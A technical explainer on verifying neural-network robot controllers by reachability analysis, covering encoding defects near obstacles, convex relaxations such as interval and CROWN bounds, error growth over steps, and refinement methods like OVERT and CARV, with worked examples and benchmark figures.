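The commands a network learns to imitate can also jump where the robot has no decision to make. Rober and colleagues found such a case in a nonlinear version of the ground robot. Its network outputs a speed v and a heading θ instead of two velocity components, and at each step the robot moves v cos θ horizontally and v sin θ vertically. They trained the network on about a million examples of the same vector field, with headings coded as numbers from 0 to 2π.

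Both 0 and 2π mean "right". Behind the obstacle, just above the positive horizontal axis, the field points right and slightly up, so θ is a little more than 0. Just below the axis, it points right and slightly down, so θ is a little less than 2π. The two directions are almost the same, but their values of θ are almost 2π apart. The output of a continuous network has to pass through every value in between, including π, which means "left". From some states near the axis, that command drives the robot back into the obstacle.

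Rober and colleagues noticed the defect because the sets they computed backward from the obstacle extended to the right. When they simulated the robot from sample states in the first of these sets, it hit the obstacle in one step. The initial set was on the left, where the backward sets did not reach, so a robot starting there was still safe for the nine steps they checked. They add that coding headings from −π to π would have put the defect on the left and made the system unsafe.

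At (−5, 0), the vector field's heading is about 38° just above the axis and 322° just below. A network that interpolates between these values passes through 180°, which turns the robot back, away from the obstacle. If 322° is coded as −38° instead, the network passes through 0°, which points the robot straight towards the obstacle. The field's speed at (−2, 0) is 0.39 on both sides of the axis, so a network that interpolates speed and heading separately keeps the robot moving right, without stalling, until it hits the square.

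### A false alarm or a real defect

The two codings describe two robots with the same training field, initial set and obstacle. Away from the axis, the robots would follow nearly the same paths, some above the obstacle and some below. A single convex set that covers both groups of paths overlaps the obstacle, so the forward check fails for both robots. The failure is a false alarm for the first robot and a correct warning for the second. The analyst can't distinguish these cases from the overlap, because the outer paths alone make the set overlap the obstacle, whatever happens in the strip between them.

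Random simulation can easily miss a strip less than a centimetre wide. Bisection, which follows from the intermediate value argument, is more direct. The analyst takes one start from which the robot passes above the obstacle and one from which it passes below, simulates the start halfway between them, and keeps the half whose ends still lead to different sides. Sixteen halvings narrow a one-metre gap to about 0.015 millimetres. If a simulated robot collides, the defect is real. If it stalls or turns back, that start is safe, but others in the strip may not be, so only a proof that covers the whole strip can show that the alarm is false.

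## How bounding the network adds motions that do not exist

A proof that covers the strip between left and right has to bound the network's commands there, where the usual bounds are loosest. The neurons that change the command from "down" to "up" switch on or off inside the strip, and affine bounds cannot reproduce a ReLU that switches. The bounds therefore include commands that the network never outputs, and the computed sets contain motions that the robot never makes. These loose bounds can cause a false alarm even if the tool never replaces a set by its convex hull.

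### Interval bounds

The simplest relaxation, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives its formulas. If the inputs x of a layer have midpoints c and half-widths r, then Wx + b has midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of W's entries. A ReLU turns the range [l, h] into [max(0, l), max(0, h)].

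Each range is exact for a single ReLU, but adding the ranges of neurons that depend on the same input introduces error. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so interval bounds put their sum between 0 and 2. But the sum is |x|, which never exceeds 1, because the two neurons are never active together.

### Affine bounds

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, developed for image classifiers, bounds each neuron by straight lines, so the bounds on the output still depend on the input. Suppose a ReLU's input z ranges over [l, h], with l negative and h positive. Its upper line is

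h(z − l)/(h − l),

which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Its lower line can be a·z for any a between 0 and 1. CROWN uses the line z if h is at least |l| and the line 0 otherwise. This choice leaves the smaller area between the lower line and the ReLU, l²/2 for the line z and h²/2 for the line 0.

To bound a whole network, CROWN works backwards from the output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons.
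2. For an upper bound, replace each neuron that has a positive weight by its upper line and each neuron that has a negative weight by its lower line. For a lower bound, do the reverse.
3. Multiply out, which gives a weighted sum of the neurons one layer earlier.
4. Repeat until only the network's input is left.

The result is two affine functions of the input, one bounding the network's output from above and one from below. The lines require the ranges [l, h], which CROWN finds by applying the same procedure to each earlier layer. For m layers of n neurons, the work grows as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

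The error of the upper line is largest at z = 0, where it equals −lh/(h − l). For a range from −r to r this is r/2, so doubling the range doubles the error. If the range does not contain zero, the ReLU is affine over it and the bounds are exact. Errors in one layer also affect the next. The weights multiply them, and the resulting wider ranges move the next layer's upper lines further from the ReLU.

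### A steering law with two neurons

Let p be a robot's height above the decision boundary, and let its steering command be

π(p) = clip(10p, −1, 1) = ReLU(10p + 1) − ReLU(10p − 1) − 1.

The robot steers up at full rate when p is above 0.1 and down at full rate when p is below −0.1. In between, the command is proportional to p. After one step its height is p′ = p + π(p). If p starts between −0.5 and 0.5, p′ lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Both neurons switch within the initial set, so both need lines:

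| Neuron | Range of its input z | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(10p + 1) | [−4, 6] | 0.6(z + 4) = 6p + 3 | z = 10p + 1 |
| ReLU(10p − 1) | [−6, 4] | 0.4(z + 6) = 4p + 2 | 0 |

The second neuron has a negative weight, so the upper bound on the command uses its lower line:

(6p + 3) − 0 − 1 = 6p + 2.

The lower bound uses the opposite lines:

(10p + 1) − (4p + 2) − 1 = 6p − 2.

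The network gives a single command at each height, but these bounds are 4 apart everywhere. Adding p to them gives a next height between 7p − 2 and 7p + 2. Over the whole initial set, that gives the range [−5.5, 5.5], which is 11 units wide, while the true range is 3.

Interval bounds are no looser here. They place the outputs of the two neurons in [0, 6] and [0, 4], so the command lies in [−5, 5] and the next height again lies in [−5.5, 5.5].

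### A wider set and false transitions inside it

If the robot's actuators cannot exceed full rate, the tool can clip the bounds to [−1, 1]. The command then lies between max(−1, 6p − 2) and min(1, 6p + 2). At p = 0.5 both bounds equal 1, and at p = −0.5 both equal −1, so the range of next heights is exactly [−1.5, 1.5]. An analyst who looked only at this range would conclude that the relaxation had introduced no error.

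Inside the range, the relaxed controller still differs from the real one. At p = 0.25, the network steers up at full rate and the robot moves to 1.25. The bounds allow any command from −0.5 to 1, so the relaxed robot may steer down and could end up at −0.25, on the wrong side of the decision boundary. This is a false transition because the robot cannot get from 0.25 to −0.25 in one step, even though both heights are reachable.

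Suppose an obstacle ahead covers the heights from −1 to 1. Under the real law, only starts within 1/11 of the boundary, about 18% of the initial set, are still at the obstacle's height after one step. Under the clipped bounds, every start within 3/7 of the boundary, about 86% of the set, can still be at that height.

In this example, the false transitions do not enlarge the interval for a tool that stores a single interval of heights per step. They do affect a tool that tries to keep the robots above the obstacle separate from those below. A union of sets or a non-convex set can leave the space in front of the obstacle empty only if the relaxed controller cannot send a robot there.

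Reducing one of these errors can increase the other. The same steering law can also be written with one ReLU inside another:

π(p) = 1 − ReLU(2 − ReLU(10p + 1)).

Baader and colleagues proved that interval bounds give the exact output range for nested ramps like these. The inner ReLU cuts off values below the lower limit, and the outer one cuts off values above the upper limit. For the steering law, the bounds are −1 and 1, while the first version gave −5 and 5. Both versions compute the same function, so the looseness of a relaxation depends on how the network represents the function as well as on the function itself.

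Everett and colleagues use this nested form in Reach-LP, adding two ReLUs to the end of a controller to impose its control limits. They advise using a lower line of slope zero for both ReLUs so that the bounds never exceed the limits. For the steering law, this gives bounds of −1 and 1 at every height. The overall range is exact, but the bounds allow a robot at any height to steer fully up or fully down.

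CROWN's usual choice of lower lines gives 6p − 2 and 6p + 2 again. With this choice, the error in one layer also increases the error in the next. The outer ReLU's input actually lies in [−4, 2], but the inner ReLU's lower line widens the computed range to [−4, 6], which raises the largest error of the outer ReLU's upper line from 1.33 to 2.4.

### The link between state and command

A tool that treats state and command as independent raises false alarms like the cart's. Reach-LP preserves some of the command's dependence on the state. For each face direction, it replaces each component of the command with its upper affine bound if increasing that component pushes the next state further in that direction, and with its lower affine bound otherwise. It still allows any command between the two bounds at a given state.

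How much this helps depends on which way the controller steers. Suppose the sign of the steering law is reversed, so that it brings the robot back to p = 0. The affine bounds on the command become −6p − 2 and −6p + 2, so the next height lies between −5p − 2 and −5p + 2. Over the initial set, this gives [−4.5, 4.5], compared with [−5.5, 5.5] when state and command are treated as independent. With the control limits, the affine bounds give about [−1.17, 1.17] and independence gives [−1.5, 1.5], while the true range is [−0.9, 0.9]. The independent range is wider because it combines the highest position with the strongest upward command, which this controller never gives there.

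The original law steers away from p = 0 and gives its strongest upward command at the highest position. Keeping the link between position and command therefore leaves the outer range unchanged, but it narrows the commands allowed at each position.

Keeping the link greatly reduced the error for the double integrator, whose controller brings the point back to the origin. CL-CROWN, which lacks the link, had an error about 400 times Reach-LP's. An earlier method that also lacked the link, but refined interval bounds with simulations, had an error about 44 times Reach-LP's. Everett and colleagues measured this error as the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around sampled states, minus one. A controller that drives a robot away from a decision boundary resembles the original steering law, not the double integrator's controller, so the double integrator result is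 a poor guide to how much Reach-LP gains across that boundary.

### Affine, semidefinite and mixed-integer encodings

Affine bounds are the cheapest of the three main encodings of a ReLU network. A semidefinite program, as in Reach-SDP, replaces the lines by quadratic conditions that it can combine across neurons. A mixed-integer program describes the ReLU exactly. It gives each neuron that may switch a variable d, equal to 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not, and requires that

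y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ h·d, and y ≤ z − l(1 − d).

Setting d = 1 forces y = z, and setting d = 0 forces y = 0. If the solver lets d take any value between 0 and 1, the conditions describe the triangle below the upper line and above both lower lines. This triangle relaxation is tighter than CROWN's pair of lines, which includes only one of the lower lines. A mixed-integer solver recovers the exact answer by fixing the variables d to 0 or 1 in turn, but in the worst case it must try exponentially many combinations.

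When Everett and colleagues split the double integrator's initial set into 16 parts for both methods, Reach-SDP was still tighter than Reach-LP but far slower. Reach-SDP had an error of 12 and took 670 seconds, while Reach-LP had an error of 34 and took 0.26 seconds. These figures include error accumulated over the time steps, so they do not measure the network bounds alone.

The gap in computation time between Reach-SDP and Reach-LP grows with network depth. Everett and colleagues trained controllers with one to ten hidden layers of five neurons each. At ten layers, Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds, while Reach-LP stayed below 0.75 seconds at every depth. Reach-LP also handled a space-station model with 270 state variables in about 25 seconds.

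*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tests a mixed-integer encoding on classifiers of handwritten digits. Everett and colleagues did not test one. Salman, Yang and colleagues bounded the robust error, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies after some small change to the pixels. The table shows results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, trained in three ways. The greedy affine method is closely related to CROWN. The true robust error lies between the lower bound and the smallest upper bound.

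| Training (largest pixel change) | Lower bound | Upper bound, mixed-integer | Upper bound, triangle | Upper bound, greedy affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (0.02) | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On adversarial examples (0.1) | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With a convex relaxation (0.1) | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The mixed-integer solver ran for up to an hour per problem on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes. It often ran out of time in the first two rows, so its bounds do not meet there even though its encoding is exact. The third network was much easier for every method because its training penalised loose bounds. The percentages do not carry over to control loops, because they come from single passes through a classifier with hundreds of inputs and no feedback.

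More recent work on control loops still relies on affine bounds. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, describe CROWN as generally faster than semidefinite verifiers and better suited to larger networks, but they do not report a timing comparison. They trained controllers to set a simulated vehicle's speed and turning rate, and added the volume of CROWN's sets to the training objective. Two policies trained with different weights on that volume moved the vehicle almost identically in simulation, but CROWN's sets were much tighter for the policy with the higher weight. A false alarm can therefore depend on details of a policy that barely affect the vehicle's motion.

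Another of their experiments shows that the computed sets can be loose even when bounding the controller adds no error. A policy steered the vehicle from a small region around (0, 1) towards a goal at (7, 7), past obstacles at (2, 4) and (8, 2). The sampled trajectories missed both obstacles, but the computed sets hit one. The policy was a single affine function, which CROWN bounds exactly, so the excess must have come from the vehicle's dynamics, which multiply the speed by the sine and cosine of the heading, and from enclosing the set again after every step. A network policy with three hidden layers, trained in the same way, passed the check over 24 steps.

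### Limits of convex relaxation

Salman and colleagues showed that a large family of fast verifiers shares a limit. These methods relax each activation function separately, and for a ReLU none of them can be tighter than the triangle relaxation. Lagrangian duality instead penalizes violations of the network's equations, but they proved that, for common activation functions, it gives the same bound as the best relaxation in the family. They used more than 22 years of processor time to compute that bound in their experiments and found that it did not greatly improve on methods that need less computation. The limit does not apply to semidefinite relaxations.

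*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxed one neuron at a time, but overcame the limit by using all of the neuron's inputs jointly instead of only their weighted sum. A verifier based on this method proved more than any verifier limited to the triangle relaxation could.

Rewriting a network can also help, as the nested steering law shows, but it cannot always make the bounds exact. Baader and colleagues proved that every monotone piecewise linear function of one variable has a ReLU network on which interval bounds are exact. For the two-variable function max(x, y), however, no finite ReLU network lets the triangle relaxation give the exact range on every box. This limit is relevant to mobile robots because their controllers usually have at least two inputs.

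Multi-neuron relaxations bound several neurons of a layer together, which excludes combinations of outputs that cannot occur. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that these relaxations are not exact in general either, even when they bound each whole layer as tightly as a convex set can. In the paper's example, the first layer maps a square to a triangle with two spikes, one along each axis, ending at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |y₁ − 1| + |y₂ − 1|, the distance to the point (1, 1) measured along the axes. The smallest true output is 1. But (1, 1) lies on the segment between the tips of the spikes, so every convex relaxation of the first layer includes it, and the computed lower bound is at most 0.

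The point (1, 1) is like an obstacle between two groups of robots, but in a space of neuron outputs instead of positions. Mao and colleagues proved that the error can be arbitrarily large for some networks, and that relaxing any fixed number of consecutive layers together does not remove the problem. An analyst can get exact bounds by rewriting the network with additional neurons or dividing its inputs into suitable convex regions. A particular controller may not be one of these difficult networks, and a safety proof may succeed without exact bounds.

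Even the tightest convex relaxation of the steering law over the whole initial set adds motions that do not exist. The law's graph, the set of all pairs (p, π(p)), includes (−0.1, −1) and (0.5, 1). Any convex region that contains the graph also contains the segment between these two points, which is below zero for every p under 0.2. Every such relaxation, including semidefinite ones, therefore allows a robot between 0 and 0.2 to steer down. The table compares the relaxations on this law, with values calculated from the formulas above.

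| Relaxation of the steering law | Range of next height | Commands allowed at p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | [−5.5, 5.5] | [−5, 5] |
| Affine bounds | [−5.5, 5.5] | [−0.5, 3.5] |
| Affine bounds with control limits | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−0.5, 1] |
| Nested form, lower lines of slope zero | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−1, 1] |
| Triangle relaxation | [−2.7, 2.7] | [−0.5, 2] |
| Convex hull of the graph | [−1.5, 1.5] | [0.17, 1] |
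| No relaxation | [−1.5, 1.5] | 1 |

These figures are for the whole initial set. On a smaller cell where neither neuron switches, affine bounds match the control law exactly.

### An exact encoding with a convex answer

A mixed-integer program adds no false transitions, but if a tool stores its exact results as one polytope per step, that polytope still contains the convex hull of the reachable states. When the ground robot's reachable positions are split above and below the obstacle, the hull overlaps the obstacle, so the check still fails.

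The analyst can avoid this false alarm by not storing a set. Chaudhury and colleagues note that a tool can build the safety condition into the computation, as extra layers after the dynamics, instead of comparing a computed set with the obstacle. A mixed-integer program can then check whether any state in the initial set leads to a state in the obstacle at step t. If the encoding represents every step from the start exactly, finding no such initial state proves safety, and finding one gives a starting state from which the robot collides. The space between the two groups of robots cannot cause a false alarm, because no initial state leads there.

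The amount of computation grows with the number of steps because each step needs its own copy of the network. The ground robot's controller has 20 hidden neurons, so each step can add up to 20 binary variables, for a total of up to 180 over nine steps.

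## How error grows from step to step

Most tools enclose the reachable states in a simple shape after each step and start the next step from that shape, which avoids needing a separate copy of the network for every step. The enclosure usually includes some states that the robot cannot reach. The tool computes the next step from those states as well as the reachable ones, and the new enclosure adds more unreachable states, a growth in error called the wrapping effect.

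### A rotated square

Suppose the initial set is a square of side 1, centred on the origin with its sides parallel to the axes, and the dynamics rotate every state by 45° about the origin at each step. There is no neural network, so no error comes from relaxing one.

After one step, the true reachable set is the starting square rotated by 45°. The smallest box around it has side √2, the length of the square's diagonal. A tool that stores only boxes discards the tilted square and rotates this box instead, so its box after two steps has side 2. The true set has then made a quarter turn and is the starting square again, so a box could have matched it exactly. Each step multiplies the side of the tool's box by √2. After ten steps the side is (√2)¹⁰ = 32 and the area is 1,024, while the true set still has area 1.

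Smaller time steps make the error worse. Rotating a square box by an angle θ of up to 90° and enclosing the result in a new axis-aligned box multiplies the side by cos θ + sin θ. A quarter turn taken in one step adds no error. Splitting it into two equal steps doubles the side, and splitting it into ten multiplies the side by 3.8. As the steps shrink towards zero, the factor approaches e^(π/2), about 4.8.

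The boxes can grow even when the system is stable. If every 45° rotation also moves the states 20% closer to the origin, the true square has side 0.11 after ten steps, while the computed box has side 3.4.

The effect depends on the shape that the tool stores. A rotated zonotope is still a zonotope, so a tool that stores zonotopes would follow the square without error. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared their tool CLIPPER, which stores boxes, with CORA, which stores zonotopes. CORA was faster on a car model (13 seconds against 79) and on two navigation problems (265 seconds against 865, and 7 against 106). In all three, the set of possible positions rotates as the heading turns. They call wrapping the likely reason CORA was faster, but did not test it separately. Over the whole suite of 12 problems, CLIPPER solved ten and CORA eight.

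### Larger sets, looser network bounds

A neural controller adds a second way for error to compound. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) points out that a set enlarged by over-approximation covers more of the nonlinear dynamics and more of the network's activation patterns. The error of affine bounds grows with the range of a switching neuron's input, so a larger set loosens the bounds on the controller's command, which enlarges the next set.

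The steering law with two neurons, π(p) = clip(10p, −1, 1), isolates this feedback. The state is a single height p, and the reachable heights always form an interval, so enclosing them in an interval adds no error. If the computed heights run from −r to r, the affine bounds allow a command of up to 10r at the top of the interval. The next interval therefore runs from −11r to 11r, even though the real robot moves by at most 1 in a step.

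| Step | True range of heights | Range from affine bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| 1 | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−5.5, 5.5] |
| 2 | [−2.5, 2.5] | [−60.5, 60.5] |
| 3 | [−3.5, 3.5] | [−665.5, 665.5] |

For starting heights between 0.2 and 0.5, neither neuron switches, and the computed range stays exact at every step. The feedback begins when the set contains the decision boundary, which happens whenever the robot can pass an obstacle on either side. Clipping the bounds to the actuator's limits makes the ranges in this example exact again but doesn't remove the false transitions inside them.

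Because errors compound, a small improvement to a single step can be worth the extra computation. In *Polyhedral Enclosures*, Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025) tested two methods of bounding the products in a car model, such as speed times the cosine of the heading. After five steps, the tighter method gave a set with 56% less volume for about 20% more computation. They expect the difference to grow over longer horizons.

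### Concrete and symbolic computation

Reach-LP uses concrete computation, which means it computes a new set enclosing the states after every step. If the sets are boxes and there are n state variables, it finds the smallest and largest value of each variable after one step from S(t). It stores these 2n numbers as S(t+1) and discards everything else.

Each step involves one copy of the network and the dynamics, so the work per step stays about the same however long the horizon is. But the box no longer records which values of one variable occur together with which values of another, or which starting state led to which current state.

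Symbolic computation keeps that information. To find the set at step t, the tool does the following:

1. Write down the equations for all t steps, from x(0) to x(t), with a copy of the network in each.
2. For each variable, find the smallest and largest value it can have at step t, over every x(0) in the initial set and subject to all the equations together.
3. Compare the resulting box with the avoid set. For step t+1, add another copy and solve again from the initial set.

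Symbolic reachability combines the equations for all the steps, so it doesn't compute each step from a box around the previous result. For the rotating square, ten steps combine into a single 450° rotation, which is equivalent to a quarter turn. The result is the starting square, with side 1 instead of the 32 produced by boxing every step.

Symbolic computation makes the problems larger. Computing all the sets over 52 steps takes 52 copies of the loop if done concretely and 1 + 2 + … + 52 = 1,378 if done symbolically, with 52 copies in the last problem alone. *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (2023), by Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, takes the symbolic approach, bounding several steps of the loop in one calculation.

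How much error this removes depends on how the solver handles the equations. With linear dynamics and an exact mixed-integer encoding of the network, the result is the smallest box around the true reachable set. With affine bounds, each copy of the network still adds relaxation error. For example, a two-step symbolic calculation of the steering law gives [−60.5, 60.5] again, because the lines that bound the second copy must hold over all the heights computed for step 1, from −5.5 to 5.5, and are as loose as before.

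### Hybrid schedules

OVERT alternates between the two kinds of computation. It handles nonlinear dynamics by replacing functions such as the sine with upper and lower bounds made of straight pieces. Together with a ReLU network, these bounds form a mixed-integer program. But a bound on the sine needs a range of angles to hold over, so even the symbolic problem depends on concrete boxes. For a block of n steps, the hybrid-symbolic algorithm works like this:

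1. Bound the dynamics over the current box, save the bounds, and compute the next box concretely. Continue until the tool has saved bounds for all n steps.
2. Solve one symbolic problem that links the saved bounds, from the box at the start of the block to the state at its end.
3. Start the next block from the resulting box.

A solver may stop before it finds the exact minimum or maximum, so OVERT uses the bound the solver has proved rather than the best value it has found. This keeps the proof valid but makes the box slightly larger.

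Blocks of five steps reduce the side of the rotating square's box after ten steps from 32 to 2. Blocks of two steps reduce it to exactly 1, because each block is a quarter turn. A longer symbolic step is not always better, since the result also depends on where the blocks end.

Sidrane and colleagues tested the schedule on a pendulum whose angle had to stay above about −12° for 25 steps. Concrete boxes were too loose to prove this for either of two controllers, but symbolic sets at steps 10, 20 and 25 were tight enough for both. Using the symbolic sets increased the computing time for the larger controller, which had two hidden layers of 50 neurons, from under four minutes to just under twelve. On the smaller controller, the verification tool NNV ran for 483 seconds without proving the property, and its sets over the first 20 steps were up to three or four orders of magnitude wider than OVERT's.

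The gain was smaller in a cruise-control problem, where the symbolic sets were only modestly tighter. Sidrane and colleagues attributed this to the behaviour of the control loop. For a car and for a cart with a rotating weight, they had to end each block after five steps to keep the programs small, and the gain over concrete computation was also smaller than for the pendulum.

Akinwande and colleagues tried to make longer blocks practical to compute with OvertPoly, the tool introduced in *Polyhedral Enclosures*. It lays a grid over the inputs of a nonlinear function, divides the grid into triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts, and bounds the function on each with one flat piece above and one below. It also omits from each program the equations that do not affect the variable in question. On a car model over 50 steps, in five blocks of ten, OvertPoly took 3,941 seconds and OVERT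 took 16,348, but OvertPoly's final set had about 60% more volume than OVERT's.

Akinwande and colleagues then varied the number of symbolic steps from 1 to 20 on a six-variable model of an aircraft's attitude. OVERT took more than three hours at three steps, while OvertPoly took less than that even at 20. But at 20 steps, OVERT's sets were several orders of magnitude tighter. OvertPoly had lost much of the precision that symbolic computation is meant to provide because its bounds on the dynamics were looser.

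Rober and colleagues use the same alternation to compute sets backward from an obstacle, where repeated boxing also compounds the error.

### CARV

A fixed schedule spends symbolic computation at chosen times, whether or not an obstacle is near. A later method by Sidrane and Tumova chooses the schedule to fit a time budget, but Rober and How object that it also ignores the safety constraints. A loose set does no harm if it misses the avoid set. Their algorithm, CARV (constraint-aware refinement for verification), therefore computes concrete boxes until one of them touches a constraint, and only then looks for a tighter one. The user sets a cap, k_max, on the number of steps in any symbolic calculation. At each step t:

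1. Compute the box S(t) concretely from S(t−1). If it misses the avoid set, go on to the next step.
2. If it overlaps the avoid set, look back through the earlier boxes, from step t−2 to step t−k_max. Whenever one of them came from a symbolic calculation, recompute S(t) symbolically from it. Stop as soon as the overlap disappears.
3. If the overlap remains, go back to the initial set in jumps of k_max steps. Recompute the box at each stop symbolically from the stop before it, and finally recompute S(t).
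4. If the new S(t) still overlaps the avoid set, report that verification has failed.

For example, suppose k_max is 10, all the boxes so far are concrete, and the first overlap occurs at step 35. CARV goes back to steps 25, 15 and 5 and then to the initial set. It computes a new box at step 5 from the initial set, then one at step 15 from the box at step 5, and so on up to step 35. No symbolic problem contains more than ten copies of the loop. Some wrapping remains, because three intermediate boxes still feed into the result, but concrete computation would have used 34. Each new box is computed from a set that contains all the reachable states at its starting step, so the proof stays valid.

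### The measurements

Rober and How compared CARV with three alternatives, all of which used CROWN's affine bounds. Partitioning splits the initial set into cells and computes concrete boxes for each. The symbolic method calculates every set from the initial set, and the hybrid method does a symbolic calculation every ten steps. Rober (2025), in *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops*, a thesis proposal, gives these results:

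| Method | Double integrator | Ground robot | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partitioning | 20.79 s | 540.10 s | not verified |
| Symbolic | 29.42 s | not verified | not verified |
| Hybrid, fixed schedule | not verified (1.77 s) | not verified (9.71 s) | not verified (35.41 s) |
| CARV | 3.11 s | 9.32 s | 32.48 s |

The times for the double integrator and the ground robot match the table in Rober and How's paper, although a figure caption there gives 13 seconds for CARV on the ground robot instead of the table's 9.32. The paper does not include the quadrotor, which has six state variables. The quadrotor result is harder to assess than the other two because the proposal does not describe the quadrotor's constraints or how finely the partitioning method split the initial set.

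This double integrator must keep its position above 0 and its velocity above −1 for 30 steps. In the run that Rober and How illustrate, the concrete box at step 5 extended below the velocity limit, but the box calculated symbolically from the initial set did not.

The ground robot has to pass two circular obstacles within 52 steps of 0.2 seconds each. Its state is a position and a heading, it moves at a constant speed of 1, and a network with hidden layers of 40, 20 and 10 neurons sets its turning rate. CARV needed only concrete boxes until step 35, when one of them overlapped the second obstacle.

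Partitioning also verified this robot, but it needed 6 × 6 × 18 = 648 cells, or 33,696 box calculations over the horizon. It took about 58 times as long as CARV and used all 32 gigabytes of the computer's memory. Rober and How found the number of cells by trial and error. The symbolic method ran out of memory after computing 40 sets in 390 seconds. Those sets were as tight as the ones from partitioning. Rober and How estimate that the full run would have taken 864 seconds.

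The hybrid method was almost as fast as CARV, but two of its boxes near the end overlapped an obstacle. Rober and How repeated the test with symbolic steps of 6 to 24. The hybrid method succeeded only at 8, and it failed there too when they enlarged both obstacles' radii by 0.002. CARV succeeded at every cap they tried from 8 upwards. They suspect that if one cap works, every larger one does too, but have not proved it.

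CARV can also handle larger obstacles with a higher cap. It verified an obstacle enlargement of 0.29 with a cap of 24, but only 0.20 with a cap of 10. Partitioning with the same cells reached 0.11.

CLIPPER applies a similar rule. It computes boxes concretely by default and uses symbolic computation only at a step where the check fails. If the check still fails, it can split the set at that step into cells and check each one separately. CLIPPER took 79 seconds on the car model that took OvertPoly over an hour, but it failed on a quadrotor with 12 state variables.

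### Why tighter steps do not open the gap

All these methods return a box at the end of each calculation, so the convex-hull problem remains. For the robot that steers around a square, a symbolic calculation of all seven steps under the ideal field could eliminate all error from wrapping and the network, but the resulting box would still overlap the obstacle. CARV would detect the overlap, refine as far as its cap allows, and report failure.

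In a successful CARV run, all the ground robot's possible trajectories pass each obstacle on the same side, even if they pass it at different times. At each step, the straight segment between any two possible positions lies inside a box that misses the obstacles. Sliding one trajectory along these segments turns it into any other. The robot moves only 0.2 units per step, far less than the obstacles' radii, so no trajectory can jump across an obstacle during the slide.

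The double integrator has no obstacle to go around because its permitted states form a convex region. The same reasoning about boxes shows that the quadrotor's possible positions at a single step never lay on opposite sides of an obstacle. CARV's results are good evidence that selective refinement controls accumulated error over long horizons, but they don't cover the case where possible positions lie on both sides of an obstacle. Rober's own proposal uses backward reachability for non-convex constraints, as part of a planned method for training controllers that are easier to verify.

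A tool can use symbolic equations to certify a two-sided passage if it never converts them into a box. OVERT can do this in its second mode, a feasibility query that checks only whether any starting state leads into the avoid set. The query can also be faster than computing sets. For the largest controller of the cart with the rotating weight, it cut the time from more than 18 hours to less than nine minutes.

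With nonlinear dynamics, the query still depends on concrete boxes for its bounds on functions such as the sine. If those boxes are loose, the solver may find a collision that the real system cannot have. Each new obstacle also needs a new query, whereas an analyst can compare stored sets with any number of obstacles. Sidrane and colleagues tested the method only on convex safe regions, defined by limits on an angle, a position or a following distance, and not on a robot that passes an obstacle on both sides.

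## Splitting the initial set

Splitting the initial set lets a tool treat trajectories that pass an obstacle on the left separately from those that pass on the right, while keeping its fast step-by-step computation. The analyst divides the initial set into cells and runs the whole verification on each one. Every starting state lies in some cell, and the sets computed for that cell contain the trajectory from that state, so the robot is safe if every cell passes.

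Splitting the initial set into smaller cells narrows the range of inputs that each neuron can receive, so fewer neurons switch within a cell, and the affine bounds on those that do are tighter. The over-approximation at each step also becomes a union of convex sets, one per cell, which can leave a gap where the obstacle is. The tool has to check these sets one at a time to preserve the gap, because a single box enclosing the whole union would cover the obstacle again.

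### The steering law on smaller cells

The steering law π(p) = clip(10p, −1, 1), where p is the robot's height above the decision boundary, shows what a cut does to the network bounds. On the cell [0, 0.5], the neuron ReLU(10p + 1) is always active, so it needs no relaxation. The input of the other neuron, ReLU(10p − 1), ranges from −1 to 4, which gives it the upper line 8p and the lower line 10p − 1. The command therefore lies between

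(10p + 1) − 8p − 1 = 2p and (10p + 1) − (10p − 1) − 1 = 1.

The controller never steers down from a state in this cell. The computed range for the next height is [0, 1.5], which matches the true range. The mirror-image cell gives [−1.5, 0], so splitting the initial set once, at zero, tightens the computed range from [−5.5, 5.5] to the exact range, [−1.5, 1.5], even without control limits.

A cut that misses the boundary gives a looser bound. On [−0.05, 0.5], the second neuron's input ranges from −1.5 to 4, and the lower bound on the command falls to about 2.73p − 0.36. The bound again allows downward steering from states up to about p = 0.13, although the real robot never steers down from above the boundary.

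| Cell of starting heights | Bounds on the command | Computed next heights | Heights above 0 that may steer down |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 6p − 2 to 6p + 2 | [−5.5, 5.5] | up to 0.33 |
| [−0.05, 0.5] | 2.73p − 0.36 to 1 | [−0.55, 1.5] | up to 0.13 |
| [0, 0.5] | 2p to 1 | [0, 1.5] | none |
| [−0.1, 0.1] | 10p (exact) | [−1.1, 1.1] | none |
| [0.1, 0.5] | 1 (exact) | [1.1, 1.5] | none |

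The difference grows at the next step. The computed range for the cell [0, 0.5] is still exact, at [0, 2.5], while the range for [−0.05, 0.5] is [−6.05, 4.95]. Tighter bounds would shrink the second range but could not prove the cell safe, because its true range after two steps is [−1.55, 2.5], which includes the heights from −1 to 1 that the obstacle ahead covers.

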